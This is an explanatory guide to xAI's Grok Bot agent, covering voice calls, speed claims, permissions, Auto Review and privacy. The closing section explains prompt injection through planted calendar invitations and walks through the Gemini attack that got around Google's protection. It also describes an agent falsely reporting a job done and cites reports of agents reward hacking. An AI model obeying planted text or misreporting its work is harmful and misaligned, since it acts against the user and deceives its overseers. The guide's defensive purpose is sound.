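Dictation turns speech into text in the message box. The user can correct the text before sending it, so dictation is the best choice for names, amounts and addresses, where one misheard word could matter. The Bot replies in text. On a computer, the user presses Cmd+D or Ctrl+D with the message box selected. On a phone, they choose Start dictation.

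A voice memo is a recording that a Bot sends as a reply. The user can play it at any time or expand it to read the transcript.

In a voice chat, the Bot answers aloud and keeps listening until the user hangs up. To start one in the desktop or phone app:

1. Open the chat with the Bot and leave the message box empty.
2. Choose Start voice chat, the button with a waveform.
3. Allow access to the microphone if the device asks.

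The button disappears when the box contains any text. If the box is empty and the button is still missing, the app probably needs an update.

On an iPhone with an Action Button, users can press the button to start a call and press it again to end the call. To set this up, they open Action Button in the iPhone's settings, swipe to Shortcut, and choose Grok Bot and then Start Voice Chat. If they don't pick a Bot for the shortcut, Grok Bot asks which one to call. Users can also run Start Voice Chat through Siri, Spotlight search or the Shortcuts app. xAI doesn't describe an equivalent for Android.

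### What a Bot can do during a call

A Bot can search the user's chats and handle interruptions during a call, as it could before October. xAI doesn't list what other jobs a Bot can do during a call. It says the Bot may follow up in the chat with results or next steps if work remains after the call. Someone could explain a research job aloud on the way to work and read the answer later.

Calls aren't fully hands-free, because approval cards and email drafts appear in the chat and xAI doesn't describe a way to approve them by voice. Locking the phone during a call probably also stops the Bot from using the phone's own apps, even if the conversation continues.

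During a call with their own Bot, users can mute the microphone, read a live transcript, look at other chats, and change the Bot's voice, speed or language. Only one call can run at a time, and group chats don't support calls. Colleagues can call a shared Team Bot only from the desktop app.

If the internet connection drops, Grok Bot first tries to reconnect by itself. In version 1.18 and later of the phone app, an ordinary phone call or FaceTime call ends the voice chat, and the user has to start a new one afterwards. On Android, a short interruption, such as a spoken direction from a map app, only pauses the voice chat. The chat keeps a card with the full transcript, so the user can check what the Bot heard.

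### Having a Bot phone a business

A Bot can also call a business, for example to book a table or ask about an order, but only in the United States. The user must first accept terms that limit calls to US businesses and people who have agreed to be contacted. Before each call, the Bot shows who it will call and waits for the user to choose Call or Cancel.

During the call, the user can follow a live transcript, hang up, or take over the conversation when that option appears. If the business asks something the Bot can't answer, the question appears on a card with a time limit, and the user can type an answer or skip it. The Bot has to ask the user before giving the business further details. Afterwards, the user can read the transcript and play the recording.

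### Whether calls use Grok Voice 3.0

Some users said calls improved in October. If they did, the most likely cause is Grok Voice 3.0, xAI's new speech model, which takes in and produces speech directly.

*SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that the model also powers Grok Bot's voice mode. *AI丨SpaceX推出語音模型Grok Voice 3.0*, a Hong Kong report by 信報財經新聞, says the same. Both articles retell xAI's announcement, so they count as a single claim by the company, though xAI is in a position to know which model its product uses.

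Neither report says which model Grok Bot used for calls before, or when it switched. The previous version, Grok Voice 2.0, came out on 29 July, about two weeks before the Grok Bot beta opened. If Grok Bot used that version until October, the difference between the two models gives a rough idea of how much calls improved.

### What the voice tests measure

The scores below appear in SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT-Live-1 is OpenAI's speech model, and Gemini 3.8 Live is Google's.

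| Test | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | GPT-Live-1 | Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Speech Index | 86.9 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5% | 97.2% | 90.1% | 97.7% |
| Speech Agent Arena | 1070 | 1011 | 1048 | 990 |
| Task Success Rate | 94.8% | 94.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Full Duplex Bench | 97.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 91.9% |

The Speech-to-Speech Index combines several tests into one score. Big Bench Audio measures how well a model reasons about problems it hears. Full Duplex Bench tests whether the model copes with pauses, takes turns properly and handles interruptions.

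In the Speech Agent Arena, people compare models in calls without knowing which is which. These comparisons give each model an Elo rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. Grok Voice 3.0 leads version 2.0 by 59 points, so people should prefer it about 58% of the time. It leads GPT-Live-1 by 22 points, so people should prefer it about 53% of the time.

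Task Success Rate, the share of tasks that the model completes in these calls, rose by only 0.2 percentage points from version 2.0 to 3.0. If Grok Bot did switch between these versions, users might notice smoother conversation, but the Bot probably wouldn't complete many more tasks.

τ-Voice, a harder test, simulates customer service calls with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. According to 杨, Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%, about the same as GPT-Live-1, with 40% less delay. This lower score suggests that the results above 90% may overstate how well the model handles everyday calls, because people often call an assistant from a street or a car. The model also had the highest accuracy score, 74%, on EVA, a test of voice agents for businesses from the software company ServiceNow.

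xAI gives the model's delay as under one second. That figure describes how quickly it responds in conversation, and a Bot that has to open a website or search a mailbox will take longer to finish the job.

These results describe the speech model, and none comes from calls to Grok Bot. A Bot also has to choose the right app, find the right message and stay within the user's permissions. To check whether calls work well enough for them, users could give a Bot the same few requests in a quiet room and on a busy street, then compare the transcripts with what they said.

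## Checking whether Grok Bot became faster

Grok Bot may well have become faster in October, but there seems to be no published measurement that shows it. xAI announced the improvement without giving a number, and the numbers being shared come from a user.

### Who claimed what

| Date | Who | Claim | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | xAI | Better "quality, polish, and speed" | None |
| October | A user | Computer tasks are faster | Three times |
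| October | A user | Replies arrive sooner | Under half the time |
| 2 November | xAI | Version 1.0 is faster in the browser and on complex work | None |
| 2 November | xAI | Version 1.0 needs fewer resources per task | None |

The two figures appeared in a user's list of the October changes, and neither seems to have an official source. xAI's product page, SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot*, gives no speed figures. Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot* draws on xAI's changelog and covers even small changes from that autumn, such as the new avatar shapes, but mentions neither figure. The user may have timed a few jobs or passed on figures from someone else.

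It's also unclear what the figures measure. "Computer tasks" could mean single clicks or whole jobs, and a faster reply could mean that the first words appear sooner or that the full answer is finished sooner. A Bot could start answering in half the time and still take as long as before to finish.

SpaceXSI made a similar-sounding claim about Grok 4.7, an AI model released on 21 September, which it advertised as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models". That compares Grok 4.7 with similar models, not with whatever Grok Bot used before, and the company's one-line description doesn't mention Grok Bot. According to Copes, the product picks a model for each task from a fixed set and switches automatically if one fails, so users can't choose a model themselves to be sure which one a Bot is running.

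SpaceXSI says that Bots in version 1.0 finish complex work faster, such as writing documents and building presentations. The company also describes Bots as more efficient, "reducing the resources required to complete tasks". Better efficiency doesn't always mean more speed, since a cheaper model may save resources but take longer. Users are most likely to notice better efficiency in their bills, because xAI charges for usage beyond the weekly allowance by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes.

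No independent test appears to have timed the same jobs before and after the October update. Copes collects many early users' stories but warns that they aren't controlled benchmarks. In one, Ryan Perry, who divided a mobile game studio's work among six Bots, reported that the cost of winning each new player fell from $15 to $1. This is an advertising result and doesn't show how quickly any Bot worked.

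### Where the time goes

When a Bot uses a website, it repeats a short cycle:

1. The Bot captures an image of the screen.
2. An AI model reads the image and chooses the next action.
3. Auto Review checks the action.
4. The Bot clicks or types.
5. The page responds, and the cycle starts again.

xAI doesn't give timings for these parts, but research on other agents suggests that the model takes up most of the time. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed agents on OSWorld, a standard set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Jobs that take a person a few minutes could take an agent tens of minutes, mostly because of calls to the model for planning and for checking its own work. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, as the model had more history to read each time.

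The researchers also worked out by hand which steps each task needs and compared 16 agents with that standard. Even the highest-scoring agents took at least 1.4 times as many steps as necessary. Grok Bot didn't exist at the time and models have become faster since, so the exact proportions may not apply to it. The cycle is the same, though, and an agent can still save time by speeding up each step or taking fewer steps.

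Some delays come from outside the model. A Bot's cloud computer can be asleep when a request arrives and has to wake up first. Websites sometimes block the computer because it connects from a data center, or show it a CAPTCHA, and the Bot may then try again several times. One recent change could have made form-filling slower. According to Copes, a Bot now enters text in its browser one character at a time and moves the mouse pointer between fields. At ten characters a second, for example, a 300-character message would take 30 seconds.

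Time spent waiting for the user can outweigh all of this. If someone has been active in the desktop app on a Mac or Windows computer, Grok Bot waits about three minutes before it alerts their phone that a Bot needs an answer. If they have just left the desk, a two-minute job could take about five minutes. Copes also reports that Bots now show fewer approval cards than at launch, so some jobs may finish sooner simply because they stop less often.

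### What a threefold gain would take

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each with 6 seconds of model time and 3 seconds of page loading. The whole job takes 20 × (6 + 3) = 180 seconds.

If an update makes the model three times faster, each step needs 2 seconds of model time, and the job takes 20 × (2 + 3) = 100 seconds. For the user, the job finishes only 1.8 times as fast as before, because the pages still take just as long to load.

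If the job also includes a 60-second wait for approval, it takes 240 seconds before the update and 160 after it, so the speedup falls to 1.5-fold.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a faster part speeds up a whole system. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here the model accounts for two thirds of the original 180 seconds and becomes three times faster, which gives 1.8 again.

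The same rule limits the speedup to three times, because the pages would still take 60 seconds to load even if the model answered instantly. A threefold gain on a job like this would almost certainly require fewer steps as well. With 2 seconds of model time per step and 12 steps instead of 20, the job would take 60 seconds, a third of the original time.

Cutting steps saves even more time if later steps are slower, as they were in *OSWorld-Human*. Suppose model time rises evenly from 3 seconds on the first step to 9 on the twentieth. The average is still 6 seconds, but the first ten steps take about 44 seconds and the last ten about 76. An agent that finishes in ten steps would then save about 76 of the 120 seconds of model time.

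The user's threefold figure is possible, but it is unlikely to hold for every job. It is more plausible for a job where the Bot used to click through unneeded pages on a website and now goes straight to the right one. A job spent mostly waiting for slow pages or for approval can't speed up nearly as much.

For jobs that run on a schedule, even a large gain in speed may hardly matter. Copes describes a Bot that Matt Palmer set up to check every hour for cancelled bookings at a bathhouse and a sushi restaurant. A table that becomes free at a random moment waits 30 minutes on average for the next check. Cutting the check from 180 to 100 seconds would reduce the average delay from 33 minutes to just under 32. Checking twice as often would help far more, but it would use more of the weekly allowance.

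### Why a connected app is often faster

The easiest way to remove steps is to use a connected app instead of a website. To find a supplier's latest email in a browser, a Bot has to open the mailbox, wait for it to load, find the search box, type a query, wait again and open the right message. Through a connected app, it can send one search request and receive the results as text.

Copes points out that one such request can replace a series of screenshots, clicks and retries, and use less of the allowance. xAI doesn't promise that connected apps are faster, but fewer steps should usually mean less time. If a job needs three requests, each with 6 seconds of model time and 1 second for the service to answer, it takes 21 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for the same job in 20 browser steps.

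There are exceptions. A search that returns hundreds of long emails gives the model a lot to read, and a Bot may have to use the browser if the app lacks the function it needs. Some connections also expire. Stripe, the payment service, ends each one a fixed time after sign-in, however often the Bot uses it, and any job that needs the connection then has to wait for the user to sign in again.

New connections could also explain why some people found Grok Bot faster in October. According to Copes, it has been able to edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides directly since 22 September. If someone asked a Bot to update a spreadsheet in August and again in October, it may have clicked through a website the first time and used a connected app the second. The job did get faster for that person, but that isn't evidence that jobs on websites without a connection did too.

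### How failures change the result

A fair comparison has to include the time Grok Bot spends on failed attempts before it gets a correct result, because a quick wrong answer doesn't save any time.

Suppose each attempt takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user starts again after every failure. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get a correct result, so the expected time is *t*/*p*. If someone also needs *c* seconds to notice each failure and restart the job, the expected time becomes

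*t*/*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The table applies this to the earlier example, with and without two minutes to notice each failure.

| | Time per attempt | Success rate | Expected time | With two minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 180 s | 90% | 200 s | 213 s |
| Faster, equally reliable | 100 s | 90% | 111 s | 124 s |
| Faster, less reliable | 100 s | 60% | 167 s | 247 s |

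In the last row, the Bot works 1.8 times as fast but, counting the user's own time, takes longer to produce a correct result. Without the user's time, the faster Bot takes as long per correct result as the slower one when its success rate is 50%.

Better reliability can save time even if the Bot works no faster. If each attempt takes 180 seconds and failed attempts are repeated, raising the success rate from 75% to 90% cuts the expected time to complete a task from 240 to 200 seconds. xAI's claim that version 1.0 is more reliable in the browser could therefore matter as much as its claim about speed.

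The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. That isn't true if a website always blocks the cloud computer, in which case retrying only wastes time. The formula also leaves out the harm a failed attempt can do, such as placing an order twice.

### A test that users can run

Most people can no longer test the October update itself, because Grok Bot requires regular app updates and much of the work happens on servers that users can't roll back. Old chats may still show when a request and its answer arrived. Grok Bot also keeps the 20 most recent runs of each routine, so in early December a weekly routine's history still reaches back to October, but a daily routine's doesn't. The weekly runs may offer a rough comparison if the job and the websites haven't changed.

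What a user can do is measure Grok Bot now and repeat the test after the next update that promises more speed. The following procedure separates the user's two claims, about computer tasks and about replies:

1. Choose three harmless tasks with answers that are easy to check. One should be a question that needs no tools, one a lookup on a public website, and one a lookup in a connected app.
2. Write each request once and reuse the exact words. For the website task, this could be "Open this page in the browser, find the price of the cheapest annual plan, and reply with the price and the page address. Don't sign in or change anything."
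3. Prepare the account in the same way each time. Use the same subscription and the same kind of device, stay signed in to the same services, and pause other Bots and routines.
4. Send a trivial browser task first, so that the cloud computer is awake.
5. Run each task ten times, mixing the order and spreading the runs over several times of day.
6. Start the clock on pressing Send, and stop it when the full answer arrives. Write down whether the answer is correct, and record any wait for approval separately.
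7. Count a run as failed if it gives a wrong answer or takes more than ten minutes.

Each test run should start in a new conversation, because a Bot that remembers the last run could repeat its answer without doing the work. Duplicating the Bot mostly prevents this, since the copy keeps the settings but not the conversation or memory. But all copies share the cloud computer's files, so the user should also delete anything an earlier run saved there. Group chats are poorly suited to the test because several Bots may spend time processing the same message.

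The subscription matters because SpaceXSI's $100-a-month Super plan and more expensive Ultra plan include priority access to models at busy times. Someone who upgrades from the $30 Premium plan between two tests could mistake the effect of the plan for the effect of an update.

The user should also check whether the Bot is clicking through the website or using a connected app. According to xAI, when a Bot reaches the sign-in page of a service that has a connected app, it uses the app if the user has connected it. A test of clicking speed can then end up measuring the app connection, which will make the times look much better even if the Bot clicks no faster. Testing on a public page that needs no sign-in avoids the problem.

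For each task, the user can report the success rate and the median time of the correct runs. The median is the middle value, so one stuck run doesn't distort it. If five runs take 80, 85, 90, 95 and 400 seconds, the average is 150 seconds, but the median is 90. To include the time spent on failed runs, the user can divide the total time of all ten runs by the number of correct ones.

Ten runs are enough to notice a threefold gain in speed if the times don't vary too much, but too few to detect a small change in reliability. If a Bot succeeds in eight runs out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%, so a rise to nine out of ten after an update could easily be luck.

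Users can also check xAI's claim about efficiency with this test by comparing how much of the weekly allowance a set of ten runs uses before and after the update. Short tasks are best, because long browser sessions and repeated retries use up the allowance quickly. People on the free trial should probably skip the test, since a single large task can use all of their credit.

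## Setting limits on what Grok Bot may do

The faster a Bot works, the less time its user has to notice a mistake and stop it, so it's best to set limits before a job starts. A new user should connect only what the job needs, tell the Bot where to stop, keep Auto Review on, add a few narrow rules, and remove access afterwards.

Most of the rules below come from xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, as last updated on 23 November 2026.

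### Connect only what a job needs

A Bot starts without access to any of the user's accounts. Leaving an account unconnected is the most dependable limit, because it doesn't require an AI model to judge an action correctly. Someone who only wants help with appointments can connect their calendar but not their mailbox.

According to xAI, a Bot can read one-time login codes that websites send to a connected Gmail or Outlook account. If it also has the saved password for a site, it can complete both steps of the login without the user. This is convenient for a shopping site but risky for an account that holds a lot of money.

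Some services let a company create an account with limited rights, such as one that can view sales figures but not edit them. xAI recommends using such accounts where possible and starting with jobs that only read information or produce a draft.

### Tell the Bot where to stop

A request can include its own limit, such as "Find two free times for a haircut on Thursday. Don't book anything or write to the salon." xAI suggests stating limits like this for sending messages, publishing, paying, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms.

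xAI's *Grok Bot security*, also updated on 23 November, calls the limit stated in the request the strongest boundary. That seems overstated, since a Bot can misread a request but can't use an account it has no access to. Stating the limit is still worthwhile because Auto Review also considers the user's own messages.

A limit set for one job may not apply to the next. To set a lasting limit, the user can write "From now on, never send a message to a customer without asking me" and tell the Bot to remember it. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* warns against relying on a Bot's memory alone for safety, so important limits should also be set as rules in Auto Review.

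Sending "Stop now" ends the work immediately but doesn't undo what the Bot has already done. If it has sent five of twelve emails, those five stay sent.

### What Auto Review checks

Auto Review, the separate AI check on a Bot's actions, is on by default and works like this:

1. The Bot proposes an action, such as changing an event through a connected app.
2. Auto Review considers the action in light of the user's messages, the user's rules and some built-in safety checks.
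3. It lets the action run, blocks it, or has the Bot show an approval card and wait.

Only the user's own messages count as requests. If an email contains the instruction "forward this to the accounts team", Auto Review shouldn't treat that as the user's permission.

According to xAI, Auto Review covers commands, requests to connected apps, computer use, changes to routines, and work that a Bot hands to other agents. It doesn't cover changes to a Bot's memory or most changes to settings. A Bot could therefore save a wrong fact about the user without any check and rely on it in later jobs. A separate setting controls commands on the user's own Mac or Windows computer, and xAI recommends changing it to "Never allow" unless a Bot has a specific reason to work there.

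xAI tells users that Auto Review checks each action, but its security documentation for companies describes a check on "risky" ones. Most actions run without an approval card either way.

If the user turns Auto Review off, Bots act without this check and the user's rules have no effect, though Grok Bot keeps them for later. xAI says the built-in safety checks apply regardless of the user's rules, but it does not say whether those checks still run when Auto Review is off.

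### Answering an approval card

An approval card shows the proposed action and details such as the recipient and text of a message. Some cards also warn that the action can't be undone or that it shares data outside the chat. On a phone, the user has to tap the card to see the full request and all the buttons.

| Choice | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | The action runs | Auto Review decides again each time |
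| Always allow | The action runs | A new rule lets similar actions run without asking |
| Deny | The action doesn't run | The Bot doesn't try or ask again until the user sends another message |

The labels vary. For example, a card that appears because of the user's own rule offers Allow and Not now.

Always allow turns a single decision into a lasting rule, though users may be tempted to choose it when cards keep appearing. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* recommends Allow once for anything that involves accounts, money or shared resources. Deny may not last long, because the Bot can propose the same action again if the user's next message is about something else. It helps to add an instruction such as "and don't send that email" to that message.

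A card from a live chat stays open if nobody answers. The 30-minute limit for routines also applies to other background work. The limit was about 10 minutes in an earlier version of xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*.

Sending a new message also closes any open card in that chat. xAI doesn't mention an exception for messages like "yes, go ahead", so users should press the button instead of typing. Changing the Auto Review settings closes open cards too. A closed card is marked Expired, and the Bot doesn't carry out the action unless the user asks it to try again.

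Group chats don't offer Always allow, and an action there needs the approval of whoever made the request.

### Example: reading the calendar and unlocking a door

Users can add their own rules in Settings, under Custom rules. They describe an action in plain words, then choose Allow automatically or Ask first. An Ask first rule always stops a matching action until the user approves it. An Allow automatically rule lets a matching action run only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop it. If an action matches both kinds of rule, the Ask first rule applies.

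Suppose an iPhone owner has given Grok Bot permission to use Calendar and Home, keeps Auto Review on, and adds two rules:

- **Allow automatically:** Read events in my phone's calendar.
- **Ask first:** Unlock a door.

| Request | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What's on today?" | Allow automatically | The Bot reads the events, unless Auto Review finds another reason to stop |
| "Unlock the front door" | Ask first | An approval card appears, even though the owner asked for this |
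| "Delete Friday's lunch" | None | Auto Review decides |
| "Turn on the hall light" | None | Auto Review decides |
| "Open the garage" | Possibly none | Auto Review may let the garage door open without asking |

Now suppose the owner gets tired of approving changes to the lights and adds a third rule: "Allow automatically: control my Apple Home devices." This rule also matches the front door lock, but unlocking the door still brings up a card because Ask first overrides Allow automatically. The garage door is less safe than before, because the new rule clearly allows Grok Bot to open it and "Unlock a door" may not cover it.

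The owner could fix this by limiting the third rule to lights and adding Ask first rules for the garage door and the security system. xAI recommends a short, narrow rule for each action and warns against broad ones such as "allow everything in the browser".

Because users write the rules in ordinary language, an AI model presumably decides whether an action matches one, so important rules are worth testing while at home. For example, the owner can ask the Bot to unlock the door, check that a card appears, and press Not now.

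A user can have up to 20 rules of each kind. If the user already has 20 Allow automatically rules, pressing Always allow on a card replaces the oldest one. Rules apply on all of the user's devices. According to the earlier version of the documentation, they worked only from the desktop computer where the user had created them.

### The settings that matter most on a phone

The Auto Review switch matters most because, when it is off and no company limit applies, a Bot uses permitted phone apps without asking. The switch is in the Bot group of the phone app's settings. xAI says that rules apply across devices but doesn't say whether the switch does, so it is worth checking on the phone itself.

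The Home permission calls for the most caution because xAI applies the same rules to locks as to lights. With Auto Review off, a vague request such as "get the house ready for guests" could unlock the front door without an approval card. Someone who only wants Grok Bot to control the lights has to allow all of Home and rely on rules for the locks. If that seems too risky, they can leave Home off and control the lights with Apple's app.

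A company's administrator can require approval for every use of a phone app. Personal accounts don't have this option, but an Ask first rule such as "Use Contacts on my phone" should have a similar effect.

The administrator's setting is called Execution on Local Computer, which is confusing because it also covers phones. On computers, its Always allow option leaves the choice to each employee, whose own setting defaults to asking every time, according to Cursor. On phones, the same option lets Bots use the permitted apps without asking. An administrator who thinks only about computers could therefore give Bots more freedom on phones than intended.

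### What Bots on the same account share

All of a user's Bots share the cloud computer and the connected apps, so using one Bot for private matters and another for work doesn't keep the information separate.

Suppose one Bot saves the user's medical bills on the cloud computer and another writes newsletters to customers. The newsletter Bot can open the bills, and a badly worded request about "the files from last week" might lead it to do so. Deleting the Bot that saved the bills doesn't prevent this, because its files and website sign-ins stay on the computer.

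xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* recommends a separate Cursor user for work that needs its own computer and logins. This may require a second subscription. It is simpler to keep the most sensitive files off the cloud computer.

An owner can share a Bot through a public link, which lets other people copy its description, skills and routines, but not the owner's files, logins or conversations. Before sharing the link, the owner should remove any customer names, internal web addresses and keys from the instructions.

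Any apps, keys and files that the owner adds to a Team Bot work in every colleague's chat. For example, if the owner adds a key to the company's customer database, every colleague with access to the Bot can use the database through the Bot.

### Passwords and payment cards

A Bot can't see the passwords in Vault, but according to xAI it can see which logins the user has saved, along with any saved contact details.

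With 1Password, the user chooses which login to share and approves the request in 1Password. The Bot can then use that login in later chats too. A password typed into an ordinary message isn't protected this way, because the model reads the message. For a key that gives software access to a service, the Bot can show a card that hides the key from the model.

Payment cards have weaker protection. xAI's 23 November documentation says that when the user is chatting in the Grok Bot app, a Bot can read the number and security code of any card in Vault and enter them at checkout. xAI's security FAQ, updated on 12 November, said that the model didn't see saved payment cards. The documentation is newer and more specific, so users should assume that a Bot can read saved cards.

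A Bot can also charge a saved payment card without approval each time. Saving the card works as standing permission because it gives the Bot everything it needs to fill in a checkout page. Auto Review may still stop a purchase, and an Ask first rule such as "Pay for anything" should make the Bot ask. But xAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save the card, which is safer because it doesn't depend on Auto Review detecting a purchase.

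Users can use a payment card without saving it by leaving "Securely save to Bot's vault" unchecked when they enter the card in a secure form. They can delete cards already saved in Vault from Settings.

A connected wallet may be a good compromise. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe's Link wallet can give an AI agent a card number that works for only one purchase.

### Where a calendar entry goes

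Suppose an iPhone owner asks a Bot, "When is my dentist's appointment?" The answer is in the phone's Calendar, but the question and the event both leave the phone:

1. The Grok Bot app sends the question to Cursor's servers.
2. The Bot asks the app for the relevant events, and the app sends them back.
3. Cursor sends the question and the events to a company that runs an AI model. This may be xAI or an outside provider.
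4. The answer returns through Cursor's servers and appears in the chat.

xAI hasn't published the exact route for phone apps. Step 2 is an inference from how phone app access works, while the other steps follow the general description in xAI's security documentation.

Several copies of the appointment may remain afterwards:

| Copy | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Original event | The phone and any calendar service it syncs with | Until the user deletes it |
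| Conversation | Outside the cloud computer, probably on Cursor's servers | xAI gives no fixed period |
| File, if the Bot makes one | The cloud computer, with a backup copy | No fixed period for personal accounts |
| Request and answer | The model provider | Not kept with Privacy Mode on, unless an abuse check flags them |

The Bot may also remember the appointment if it seems important. Deleting the event from the phone or files from the cloud computer doesn't delete the conversation about it.

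The cloud computers are in the United States. Customers who need all storage and AI processing to stay there have to join a separate Cursor program.

Privacy Mode, a setting in the user's Cursor account, determines whether Cursor or a model provider may train AI on the appointment. Neither may do so while the setting is on, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If it is off, Cursor may store prompts and use them for training. A June copy of the overview, from before Grok Bot existed, deals mainly with code. But a question sent to a model with a calendar event is also a prompt, so the safest assumption is that the same rule applies.

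Cursor has been less clear about training by xAI. Its help page *Privacy and data* answers a question about this by saying that Grok Bot has "its own data flows". The reply to yu-iskw in the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* says more directly that Privacy Mode covers Grok Bot and rules out training by xAI. xAI's November documentation makes a similar promise for teams. Privacy Mode therefore probably protects individual users too, and it makes sense to turn it on before connecting anything personal.

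However, individual users have weaker contractual protection. Cursor's data processing agreement, the contract on how it handles customers' personal data, covers only Teams and Enterprise plans. It requires Cursor to delete or return the data within 30 days of a written request after the service ends. People on individual plans have to ask the support team to delete personal files from the cloud computer, and Cursor gives no deadline for doing so.

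Users have reason to be careful even with Privacy Mode on. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding tool from the same company, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised to delete the data, but developers with passwords or keys in their code might still have had to replace them, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The report wasn't about Grok Bot, but it shows the risk of putting passwords and keys in ordinary chats or files.

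### Which controls only Enterprise customers get

Companies can buy Cursor's Teams plan online or arrange an Enterprise plan, and many of the stronger controls come only with Enterprise. The table is based on the November security documentation and a late October copy of Cursor's guide for administrators.

| Control | Teams | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Block connected apps | Yes | Yes |
| Limit Bots' use of employees' computers and phones | Yes | Yes |
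| Give all Bots standing instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Turn Grok Bot off for everyone | No | Yes |
| Limit which websites Bots can reach | No | Yes |
| Keep employees from turning Auto Review off | No | Yes |
| Set Auto Review rules for everyone | No | Yes |
| Record what Bots do | No | Yes |
| Check requests to AI models with the company's own security server | No | Yes, in beta |
| Shut down or delete employees' cloud computers | No | Yes |

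A company on the Teams plan can block the Gmail connection but can't stop a Bot from opening Gmail's website. The company can also tell all Bots to ask before paying, but an employee can turn off the check that would catch a Bot ignoring the instruction.

Some of these Enterprise controls are off until an administrator turns them on. By default, Bots can reach any website and employees can turn off Auto Review. Unless the administrator enforces Auto Review, Team Bots also run without it in chats where nobody can answer an approval card.

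The controls have gaps even when they are on. An administrator can block up to 50 websites, but xAI describes this as "best effort", since a Bot can get around the block by using a site's numeric address. A stricter option is to list the only sites that Bots may visit, though the list doesn't cover connected apps unless the administrator turns on another setting.

The recording function keeps data for 90 days but leaves out message text and screenshots. It could show that a Bot used a calendar, but not the details of the appointment.

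### Removing access afterwards

When a job is over, the user should remove the access it needed:

1. Pause or delete its routines. Hiding a Bot from the sidebar doesn't stop them.
2. Sign out of the websites it used in the cloud computer's browser.
3. Remove connected apps that no other job needs, then withdraw Grok Bot's access in each service's own settings.
4. Delete sensitive files from the cloud computer, including those in the shared folder, /workspace.
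5. Delete payment cards and logins from Vault if no other job needs them, and disconnect 1Password if no Bot still uses it.
6. Turn off unneeded permissions in the phone's own settings.

The user can delete the Bot last, since its chat may help them remember which accounts and files it used. They should sign out of Grok Bot on a phone before selling it or giving it away, because "Manage your devices" has no option to remove a phone.

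## How Grok Bot can be misled or make mistakes

Even a Bot with narrow permissions can do harm. It may misunderstand the user, follow an instruction someone else planted in an email or invitation, or report a job as finished when it isn't.

### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a user says on a Wednesday, "Remind me to call the plumber next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week. The Bot misunderstands and sets the reminder for that same week's Friday. The user can see the wrong date by opening the reminder.

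A stranger could send the user a meeting invitation whose title tells AI assistants to turn up the heating. When the user asks, "What's on today?", the Bot could read the title along with the real events and follow the instruction. The user may notice that the house is warm, or see an approval card for something they never requested, but they may notice nothing if the stranger wanted information instead.

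A false report is often the hardest failure to spot. For example, a user might ask a Bot to delete the reminders they have already dealt with. The Bot deletes every overdue reminder without checking whether the user has dealt with it, then reports that the list is up to date. Because the list looks tidy, the user doesn't discover the problem until they miss a bill.

If Grok Bot says it can't reach the phone, the cause is probably a closed app or a missing permission rather than a mistake by the Bot.

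*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of what people complain about. The site has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. Reports can have more than one label, and 43% are labeled overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, which means cheating to make a task look successful. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3% describe severe harm.

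Nobody has verified these reports, and many come from sites popular with programmers. People also can't report what they don't notice, so the collection probably undercounts false reports and hidden attacks.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the contents of an email as text. Software can label where each part came from, but the model still has to distinguish commands from material to read. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for a command. Words in an event title can be enough, so the outsider doesn't need to break into the account or run a program on the phone.

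The danger is greatest when one agent can read outsiders' text, see private data and take actions. Grok Bot could already do all of this through email and the web. The October update added access to the phone's contacts, location and calendar, where strangers' invitations may appear. On iPhones it also added access to Apple Home, which can include door locks. Since November, a Bot with access to Messages on a Mac can also read texts from outsiders and send replies.

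An attack can therefore start in one app and take effect in another. For example, a Bot that reads an instruction planted in the calendar might try to carry it out through Home.

Phone app access works only while Grok Bot is open, so a Bot can't use it to unlock a door overnight while the phone is locked. But people open the app to ask about their day, which is when a Bot reads the invitations.

### The invitations that misled Gemini

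Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that such attacks could work on a widely used product. They targeted Google's Gemini assistant, using only their own accounts. An attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. The attacks on home devices worked like this:

1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the title.
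3. The user gave an ordinary reply, such as "thanks".
4. Gemini carried out the planted instruction.

The delay helped the attack get around one of Google's protections. The part of Gemini that read the calendar couldn't start the part that controlled the home, but it passed the event titles to the main model, which could start both.

The researchers used this method to open windows, turn on a boiler and switch on lights. In other demonstrations, Gemini deleted an event, sent meeting titles to an outside website and started a Zoom video call on an Android phone. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed against other people.

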